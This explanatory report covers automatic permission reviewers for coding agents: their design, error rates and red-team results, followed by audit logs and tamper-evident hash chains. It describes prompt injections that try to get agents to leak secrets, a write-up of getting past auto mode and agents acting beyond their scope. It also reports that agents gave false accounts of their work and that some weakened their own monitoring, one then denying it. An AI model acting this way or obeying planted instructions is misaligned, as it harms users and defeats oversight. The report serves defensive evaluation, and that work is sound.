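6. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's March description, an unattended run ends at that point because there is nobody to ask.

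The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. It doesn't see tool results either, which keeps most planted instructions away from it. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send `.env` to a stranger, the classifier sees only a tool call that would send secrets to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to refuse it.

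Under this restriction, if the agent tries to cancel job 4127, the classifier doesn't receive the earlier listing that showed whose job it was. Anthropic nevertheless found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. The classifier missed the fewest of these when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

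The classifier doesn't receive tool results, so a separate detector scans them for prompt injection and adds a warning before the agent reads them. When an agent delegates work, the classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, because the parent's instruction looks just like a user request inside the sub-agent. The classifier reviews the sub-agent's actions again before the results return to the parent.

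The classifier's policy is a set of rules in ordinary language. According to Anthropic, they fall into four layers:

- A hard denial always blocks. The built-in one covers sending sensitive data outside the trusted boundary.
- A soft denial blocks destructive actions, such as a force push (overwriting a branch's history on the server), unless an exception applies.
- An allow entry makes a standing exception to a soft denial.
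- The user's own words can also override a soft denial, but only if they describe the exact action. "Force-push this branch" is enough, while "clean up the repo" is not.

By default, the classifier trusts only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies. An organisation has to describe any other servers it trusts. The classifier ignores policy entries in the project's own settings files, since a malicious repository could otherwise supply its own exceptions. A developer's personal allow entry can override an organisation's soft denial, but not a managed deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier.

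### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, acts only where Codex would otherwise have stopped to ask a person. The agent works inside its sandbox without review. When it tries to run a command or edit a file outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, open a new website or use an outside tool that needs approval, Codex sends the request to a second agent. Turning on Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox.

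The reviewing agent sees more than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it sees the user's messages, the agent's visible progress reports, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
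| What it reviews | Most actions except reads, edits in the project and commands under narrow allow rules | Requests that would otherwise go to a person, mainly to leave the sandbox |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden | Visible progress reports only |
| Tool results | Hidden | Shown in shortened form |
| Refusals before it stops the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |

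If a user disagrees with Auto-review, they can approve one refused action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer, which takes the user's approval into account but can refuse again if the policy requires more than user approval for that kind of action.

If the sandbox is well configured, Codex's design is safer when the reviewer makes a mistake, because the sandbox still limits every action that didn't need review. But Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so it can't stop an agent from deleting a day's uncommitted work there. Auto mode checks many more commands, but Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so there may be no other safeguard when the classifier wrongly allows one. A developer using auto mode should therefore turn on the sandbox.

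### Error rates in the companies' own tests

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A miss lets a dangerous action run, and a false block stops a harmless one. Anthropic measured auto mode's misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and its false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by employees.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
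|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure represents about nine misses, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as consent to a force push.

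Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. People therefore faced three interruptions instead of 720. This is good evidence that Auto-review is convenient for users, but it can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

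Trębacz and colleagues measure safety by recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer stops. Recall was 90.3% for artificial overeager actions and 99.3% for prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The second figure fell to 90.2% when injections that deleted or altered data were included, although the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious. Recall was 96.1% on a third test, MonitoringBench, but that test counted a session as a success if the reviewer refused any action in it. These results don't show that Auto-review is more accurate than auto mode, because OpenAI used artificial cases and Anthropic's 17% comes from real ones.

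Even a low error rate produces many false blocks when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and auto mode performs as it did in Anthropic's tests.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 8.3 | 40 |
| Allowed | 1.7 | 9,950 |

The chance that a blocked action really is dangerous is

*P*(dangerous | blocked) = (10 × 0.83) / (10 × 0.83 + 9,990 × 0.004) ≈ 0.17,

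or about one in six. With the first stage alone, the classifier would stop about one more dangerous action, at the price of roughly 850 false blocks instead of 40.

A false block usually requires only a retry, so 40 of them are tolerable. But they could teach users that refusals are mostly mistakes, and if users start overriding refusals by habit, the old fatigue has returned. At these assumed rates, the reviewer would also miss about seven dangerous actions a month for a team whose agents take 10,000 actions a week.

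### The study with 1,053 paid testers

Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what a person would have done with the same requests. Anthropic addressed this in August 2026 with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid through a research vendor, who did a coding task in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned their approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

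The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve every command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

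A gap this large would be hard to explain away, and it is strong evidence against relying on routine approval requests to catch an occasional disaster. But the setting probably made the testers less careful than a developer at work. They had no project, customers or data of their own to lose, and they may reasonably have assumed the test environment was safe. Fatigue can't fully explain the result, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

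The commands may also have favoured the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command is easy to recognise from its text. Many real mistakes involve an ordinary command aimed at the wrong target, and in those cases a developer may know something the classifier doesn't. The experiment didn't measure how often the classifier blocked safe commands. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%, so readers need a false-block rate from other tests to interpret the 89%.

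People did much better in Yan's study of an imaginary assistant, blocking about 60% of the overreaching actions. But they were judging a short series of plainly worded requests, which is far easier than spotting one dangerous shell command among dozens of routine ones. Having a model refer doubtful cases to a person didn't solve the problem either. Yan found that participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions the model referred.

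### Real sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from real Claude Code use in May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The auto mode rate was lower at every level of severity.

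This result comes from real use rather than an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits or done different work. Developers might, for example, keep manual approval for production systems, where serious harm is more likely. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

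Two outside organisations tested auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the repository, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had missed, which suggests a general improvement.

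Anthropic commissioned the second evaluation from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026.

| Agent | Automatic review | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | None | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | None, with full access | 19.03% |

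The zero result is very weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The Codex results are better evidence of a reviewer's value. Attacks succeeded less than a third as often with Auto-review as with full access, though the sandbox may account for some of that difference. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in the companies' browser products, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

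In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published later in August, wunderwuzzi (2026) reported getting past auto mode in most attempts in a small test. A fixed set of attacks can't represent an attacker who studies one product and keeps adjusting. OpenAI also found weaknesses in Auto-review when people and automated systems attacked it, and does not expect such reviewers to provide firm guarantees.

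### What independent researchers found

The first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced far worse results. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Each request had a clear purpose, but the exact targets or the risk was unclear. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the correct targets (95% confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4%).

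This was partly because auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all state-changing actions. When the expected command was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so these results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. They show how much a reviewer's error rate depends on how clearly the user has written the request.

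In a November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same 128 requests to find out why reviewers fail. While the agents worked, Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's approved 93% and that of Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%. The reviewers also blocked so many legitimate actions that the study found no reliable evidence that any of them could tell legitimate actions from out-of-scope ones.

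In one example, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The correct answer allowed only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The agent proposed deleting someone else's files, and the reviewer approved it. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating the permitted environment, owner and component (or, for branches, which ones were protected), and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

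| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | With the scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures without the scope differ slightly from those in the original run because the reviewers don't always give the same answer twice. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

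A stronger reviewing model did not make either reviewer reliable. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 out-of-scope actions with the standard model and 82 with a stronger one. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model refused to answer any second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

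Showing the reviewer tool results made no overall difference to misses when the scope was missing, but it helped a lot once the scope was clear. In a common test across nine models, stating the scope cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and letting the models also read tool results cut it to 2%. For example, when an agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the reviewer may know that only Alex's jobs are permitted, but it can't apply that rule without seeing whose job it is. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results therefore protects the classifier from planted text but leaves it unable to check some clear rules.

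The reviewer still made some errors when it had the facts. In one run where the scope was stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It then approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible, which is a poor reason to approve an action the user has ruled out.

Stating the scope of each task gave the clearest benefit, before any review took place. When all three agents repeated the tasks with sentences stating the scope, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. These sentences were complete and correct because Yang and colleagues took them from the benchmark's answers. A real user will forget some restrictions, and the study did not test incomplete statements or deliberate attacks.

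### Does a person have to take part?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used their survey of 21 production agent systems to argue that human participation in security decisions is indispensable. They give five reasons:

1. Users' requests are too imprecise to serve as the standard for judging actions.
2. Some requests lack information that only the user has, and a better model can't supply it.
3. An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewing model too.
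4. A rule that a user states directly is more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.
5. Every system in the survey relied on people to approve actions, set boundaries or write policies, and none trusted a model alone.

The fifth reason is now out of date. The survey describes products as of April 2026 and lists none that use a model to check each action against the user's request, although Anthropic had described auto mode in March. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. In November, Kiro added a reviewer that allows routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and refers uncertain cases to the user. Codex has been slower to change. According to its documentation in May,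 users still had to answer requests themselves unless they chose Auto-review.

Adoption is weak evidence of safety, and so is the new default, because companies have commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, but that doesn't measure safety. People also still write the rules and respond when the reviewer has refused too often.

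The second reason is much stronger, and Yang and colleagues' results support it. Larger models did not make up for a missing restriction, but adding one sentence from someone who knew it removed most of the errors. That person can supply the sentence before the work starts, so the results support having people define the task but don't show that people need to approve each command.

The companies' own findings confirm that attacks on automatic reviewers are a real concern. Withholding tool results reduces the risk because the reviewer doesn't read most of the text an attacker controls. People can be deceived too, particularly if the agent writes the explanation they read. Wang and colleagues are right that a direct rule about file paths is more dependable than a model's judgement. But clicking "approve" on the fiftieth request of the day is a much less reliable expression of what someone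 wants than such a rule, and they concede that approval fatigue has broken the current form of human participation. They compare the problem with browser security warnings, which people ignored until researchers made them simpler and less frequent. They propose that models draft policies and filter requests while people keep the final say.

Anthropic bases its case for the new default on a comparison between auto mode and what the average user does, and on that comparison the evidence favours auto mode. The evidence doesn't show that auto mode beats a careful engineer reviewing a change to a live database. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and its current documentation recommends manual approval for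 sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

That advice is sensible, but it assumes a kind of attention that the 1,053 testers rarely gave. Switching a whole session to manual approval would bring back the routine requests and the fatigue they cause. It makes more sense to let the automatic reviewer handle ordinary actions and require a person's approval for a few named ones, so that requests are rare enough to get proper attention. In Claude Code, an explicit ask rule does this by forcing a request even in auto mode. Settling the dispute would require comparing a well-informed person with an automatic reviewer on the same few high-stakes requests, which nobody has yet done.

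### Who reviews the refund fix

For the refund bug, an automatic reviewer can reasonably decide whether to allow the library download. The agent's copy contains no live keys, so a wrong approval would do limited harm, and a wrong refusal would only delay one test. The tool list and the lack of live keys block real refunds regardless of what any reviewer decides.

The public reply to a customer still needs the developer's approval. In Claude Code, the developer writes an ask rule for the posting tool. In Codex, Auto-review could handle that approval request too, so it is simpler not to give the agent the posting tool, and to have it draft the reply for the developer to post.

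The developer also adds the scope to the original request:

- Change only the refund code and its tests.
- Push only to the branch `refund-fix`, and leave everyone else's branches alone.
- Install only `coin-rounding` 3.2, from `packages.example`.

These three lines take a minute to write, and both the agent and the reviewer will read them. Neither product's reviewer would normally see edits inside the project, so the agent might still break one of the lines with such an edit. The developer therefore compares the list of changed files with the first line before accepting the pull request.

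A team can require that last check on GitHub. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file that sets how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve instead. The shop could let Claude approve corrections to its help pages and require a person to approve any change in the refund folder.

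## Recording what the agent did and on whose authority

Suppose a month after the shop accepts the refund fix, the makers of `coin-rounding` announce that version 3.2 contained code that steals passwords. The shop needs to know whether its agent installed that version, who allowed it and what the installer could reach. With a good audit record, the developer can find the answers in minutes. Without one, the developer has to reconstruct them from the agent's transcript and the computer's logs, which usually leave gaps.

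### Why a transcript or a system log is not enough

A transcript is a reasonable place to start because it contains the user's request and the agent's tool calls. But it also contains the model's account of its own work, which was false in some of the file-damage reports that Zhong and colleagues studied.

Transcripts also tend to leave out who authorised each action. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran existing agent transcripts through a program for detecting forbidden sequences of actions. The transcripts rarely included approvals and never included times. The program caught most of the attacks, but without that information it also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

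System logs can show that a program started, a file changed or something tried to connect to the network. According to OpenAI, such logs are useful for investigating Codex, but the security team has to work out what the user wanted. In the refund task, a system log might show that `make` started and connected to `packages.example`. It wouldn't show that the developer had limited the agent to one library, or that an automatic reviewer had allowed the download. If the agent ran under the developer's account, the log might name the developer as the person who ran the command.

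*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent's tool calls were justified. For example, a refund fix could pass every test even if the agent had opened a colleague's private files while making it.

### The fields of an audit record

A useful record has a separate field for each question that an investigator is likely to ask.

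| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Time | When the action started and finished, by the runtime's clock |
| Actor | The agent or sub-agent that made the call |
| Responsible person | The person for whom the agent was working |
| Tool and arguments | The exact call |
| Authority | The rule or approval that allowed the call, and who or what made the decision |
| Source of the inputs | The messages, files and web pages that the agent had received, with a hash of each |
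| Result | Success, failure or refusal, with any error |
| Changed objects | The files, branches or payments that the action created, changed or deleted |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar list for a logging system of the same name. The system records both the call the model proposed and the call that ran, which can differ if a hook changes the arguments. It also records hashes of the agent program and its tools. If one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's record points to the request in the first agent's log.

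For the library download, the record might look like this. The identifiers and hashes are invented.

```
record:       42
time:         2026-12-04, 14:07:12 to 14:07:35 UTC
actor:        main agent, session refund-fix-01
responsible:  dev-12
tool:         shell
proposed:     make test-deps
ran:          make test-deps
authority:    approval 7, single use, by the automatic reviewer
              rule "ask before network access", policy version 5
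inputs:       request from dev-12, hash 5d0e
              Makefile, hash 9c1e
limits:       file profile refund-fix, version 2
              network: packages.example only
result:       success
changed:      created libs/coin-rounding, version 3.2, hash e27b
```

The agent installed the bad version, and the automatic reviewer allowed it under the scope that `dev-12` had set. The file profile let the installer read `.env.test` but not the live keys, so the shop should replace its test credentials. A search for the hash `e27b` would find any other session that installed the same files.

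The runtime has to fill in these fields from facts it holds itself. If the agent's explanation is worth keeping, it belongs in a separate field labeled as the agent's. The runtime should also write part of the record before the action starts and complete it afterwards. Otherwise, a crash just after the action could leave a change with no record.

The source of the inputs is the hardest field to record correctly, because an attacker can write a false source into a web page or file. In the study of replayed transcripts, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The researchers fixed this by linking each tool result to the call that produced it and ignoring any claims about sources in the text.

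An accurate list of inputs shows what the model received, but can't prove which input caused an action. Logging the model's reasoning wouldn't prove this either, since that reasoning can be false. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it can raise privacy problems and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Leaving it out matters little for questions of authority, since the rules and approvals determine what the agent was allowed to do.

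Separate fields also make records easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check that had applied to a destructive action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. They wrote both the incident and the queries, and a skilled investigator could have written a better text search, so the advantage would probably be smaller in practice. It should still grow with the size of the log.

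### OpenTelemetry and what Codex exports

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for describing what a program does and sending the descriptions to a monitoring system. Its traces follow one request through the program. Each step in a trace is a span, which has a name, a start time and an end time, and usually points to the larger step that contains it. Part of a trace of the refund task could look like this:

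```
Fix the refund bug              0–95 s
    Model call                  0–8 s
    Shell: make test-deps       8–31 s
        Automatic review        8–12 s
    Model call                  31–44 s
```

A trace like this is good for finding slow or failed steps. Developers can also add audit fields by attaching their own information to a span. But Shah and Kathrotia found that current OpenTelemetry conventions for AI software don't cover several facts an investigator may need, such as how far to trust each input, how often the agent has used an approval, or which instructions were left out of a summary.

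OpenTelemetry also has a format for logs, which Codex can use to export five kinds of event:

- the user's requests
- decisions about approvals
- the results of tool calls
- the use of MCP servers
- connections that the network proxy allowed or denied

OpenAI's own configuration explicitly includes the text of users' requests. This makes the log much more useful for working out what a user wanted, but it also captures any customer details they pasted in. Business and education customers can also get Codex activity logs through OpenAI's compliance service.

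When security software reports that Codex did something unusual, a separate AI agent at OpenAI checks these logs for the original request, tool calls and results, approvals and any relevant network decisions. The security team then reviews the agent's analysis to decide whether the cause was normal behaviour, an honest mistake or something more serious. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the analysis is right.

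An agent that reads logs needs its own limits, because tool results can contain planted instructions. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack in which false entries in monitoring data led agents to compromise the computer systems they managed. An agent that investigates incidents should therefore be able to read the logs but not change permissions or close a case by itself.

### Comparing three kinds of record

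In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the choice of record matters. They used 240 multi-step agent runs. Half were harmless and included approved high-privilege actions, summaries and rollbacks. The other half each contained a planted fault, with 20 runs for each of six types:

- Text from outside carried instructions and a false label of its source.
- A summary dropped one of the user's restrictions.
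- The agent's saved notes lost the limits that came with their original source.
- The agent reused an approval after a rollback.
- A rollback left discarded text active on the model's server.
- A sub-agent exceeded its permissions or misused untrusted data.

One kind of record listed only tool calls, and another was an ordinary OpenTelemetry trace. The fullest kind also covered each time the runtime moved information, for example from a web page into the prompt or from the prompt into a summary. It included the source of each piece of text, the approvals in force and what each summary had changed.

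| Record | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs flagged, of 120 | Faulty step found, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| OpenTelemetry trace | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Fuller record, fixed checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Fuller record, with checks by a model | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The OpenTelemetry trace kept no lasting record of approvals, so it raised false alarms about permitted high-privilege actions. The fixed checks on the fuller record missed only summaries that reworded a restriction and changed its meaning but kept every exact name and number. A model could catch most of these.

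Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the fuller record to see which mattered most. They could find the faulty step in only 58 runs after removing the links between inputs and outputs, in 78 after removing approvals and the links to the server's saved state, and in 100 after removing the record of changes made by summaries. A developer who already has ordinary traces should therefore probably add the source of each input first, then approvals.

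Shah and Kathrotia planted the faults at the points the fuller record was designed to cover, which favoured that record. Several faults began while the runtime was summarising, saving or restoring text, where a log of tool calls is unlikely to reveal them. These controlled tests show that the fuller record contained the information needed to find the planted faults, but they don't show how many real failures it would catch in live work.

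Other researchers have also found some evidence that ordinary logs make diagnosis difficult. On a benchmark of failure logs from groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2% of cases. Newer methods do better, but they have to infer which events influenced others when the log doesn't record it.

The fuller records took little time or space. Writing one typically added 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds (millionths of a second), depending on the kind of event, and the average record was 524 bytes. A run with a thousand records would need about half a megabyte. These times don't include checks by a model, each of which needs another model call. Screenshots take far more space, and a thousand of them could need several gigabytes.

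### How a hash chain reveals changes

A record is weak evidence if someone could have edited it later. A hash chain makes edits easier to detect by storing, in each entry, a hash of the entry before it:

*p*(*i*) = *H*(*e*(*i* − 1)).

Here *e*(*i*) is the whole of entry *i*, *p*(*i*) is the hash stored inside it, and *H* is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it contains a fixed value instead. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

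| Entry | Event | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent edits the refund code | `0000` | `a41c` |
| 2 | The automatic reviewer allows `make test-deps` | `a41c` | `7be2` |
| 3 | The agent pushes the branch `refund-fix` | `7be2` | `d905` |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to say that the developer allowed the download. The entry's hash changes from `7be2` to, for example, `19f3`, but entry 3 still contains the old hash. A program that recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

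The chain can't reveal a change to entry 3, because no later entry contains its hash. Somebody could also delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two entries. A person who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 2, put its new hash in entry 3 and hide the edit. Saving the latest hash, `d905`, somewhere that person can't change makes all three changes detectable.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits, nine of the ten deletions and every change of order. It missed the edit and the deletion at the final entry, as well as every fork, which is a second, internally valid version of the log with the same beginning.

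Agent Flight Recorder closes these gaps by putting entries into groups of 100. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one hash represents the whole group. This structure is called a Merkle tree. An investigator can confirm that one entry belongs to the group by checking about seven hashes, without seeing the other 99 entries. The system then links the groups together with

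*R*(*t*) = *H*(*M*(*t*) ‖ *R*(*t* − 1)),

where *M*(*t*) is the hash for group *t*, *R*(*t*) is the linked hash, and ‖ means joining two values. It can publish *R*(*t*) on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. In the test, grouping the entries revealed the changes at the end of the log, and publishing the hashes revealed all ten forks.

The table shows what each part of the system cost in a test with 10,000 made-up agent actions.

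| System | Median time per entry | Size per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 bytes |
| Separate fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 476 bytes |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 bytes |
| With groups of 100 | 48.8 µs | 512 bytes |
| With hashes ready to publish | 47.6 µs | 512 bytes |

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full system as adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, but these are totals, and the increase over the plain log was about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Closing a group took up to about 30 milliseconds, which is still short compared with most model calls. On 38 actions from real coding sessions, the full system added about 14 microseconds per action.

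Publishing hashes for 100,000 entries would cost an estimated $2.30 on a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The shop has no reason to pay for either. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a public blockchain when organisations may end up in a dispute and haven't agreed on a neutral party to keep the evidence. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough.

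A hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. It also can't show that an entry was true when the runtime wrote it, so an attacker who takes over the runtime can add false entries to a valid chain. If the log contains only a document's hash and the shop loses the document, the shop can't recover the document from the hash.

An independent record can reveal actions that never reached the audit log. For example, the payment provider keeps its own list of refunds, which the shop can compare with the log each night. If a refund is on the provider's list but not in the log, somebody or something has bypassed the runtime. The code-hosting service's list of pushes can serve the same purpose.

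### Keeping the log and its settings out of the agent's reach

An agent that can write to its own log could delete evidence while clearing disk space or following a planted instruction. If it can change the runtime's settings, it could also turn logging off. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine work and that one had then denied it.

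The log should therefore be on another machine or in a separate account. The runtime needs a credential that can add entries but can't change or delete them, and commands that the agent runs must not be able to read that credential. Sending the log to a program on the developer's machine, as in OpenAI's published configuration, is safe only if that program quickly passes the entries on, because until then the only copy is on the computer where the agent works. A rollback must not restore an old version of the log.

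An agent could also make the log less useful without editing it, by using a route that nobody records or by producing so many entries that the important ones are hard to find. Shah and Kathrotia solve neither problem. An alert for a sudden rise in entries, or for none arriving while a session is active, would help with both and is easy to add.

The developer must also decide what happens when the log is unavailable. If every action had to stop, a network fault could halt harmless edits. But if everything continued, an attacker could block the log and then act without leaving a record. For the refund task, edits in the agent's copy can continue while the runtime stores their log entries temporarily. Downloads and pushes should wait until the log works again, because they affect things outside the copy.

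### What to keep and for how long

A record of everything an agent reads and does would help in an investigation, but it would also include passwords, customer details and a close account of how each employee works. The shop can avoid storing much of this by keeping some information in full and only a hash of the rest.

| Information | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Time, tool, decision, result and names of changed files | Full text |
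| Approval request as the person or reviewer saw it | Full text, with restricted access |
| Source code the agent read | The hash and the Git version, because the repository already holds the text |
| Customer's account number | A keyed hash |
| Customer's bug report | Encrypted text, for a limited time |
| Passwords and live keys | Nothing |

An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short account number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key, so people without the key can't do this. The shop can still tell whether two records concern the same customer, since the same number always gives the same result. A hash is a poor choice for anything a person will later need to read. Shah and Kathrotia recommend an encrypted or limited-access store for the full text of tool arguments, transcripts and restrictions that a summary dropped.

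Deleting personal data from a hash chain is awkward because removing an entry breaks the chain. Agent Flight Recorder therefore puts only a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and stores the encrypted content separately. The shop can later delete the content without invalidating the chain.

Each entry's content has its own encryption key, so an auditor who needs three records out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. Deleting one of these keys doesn't erase the content, because the system can recompute the key from a group key, which itself comes from a master key. To erase one customer's details by destroying keys, the shop would have to make sure that nobody could recompute those keys, and re-encrypt the other records it wanted to keep. A small shop would find it simpler to give each sensitive record its own random key. Destroying that key also makes any backup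 copies of the record unreadable.

Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Compliance depends partly on whether the remaining fields, such as the time and the staff identifier, still reveal who the record is about.

The shop could keep the short records for a year and the full transcripts for 60 days. People discover some problems, such as the bad library, only weeks later, and the short record is usually enough to identify the affected sessions. When an agent saves notes for future sessions, however, Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the part of the conversation that each note came from for as long as the note exists, because otherwise nobody can trace a false note to its source.

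Few people need to read these records, and nobody whose work they cover should be able to delete them single-handedly. OpenAI also uses its Codex logs to see how staff are adopting the tool and where its settings need adjusting. Totals are enough for that purpose, so the people doing it don't need to read individual requests.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and systems that are part of products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. A coding agent that fixes a shop's refund software is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

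The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the results. For other high-risk systems, the provider has to work out which events and fields serve the three purposes. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain.

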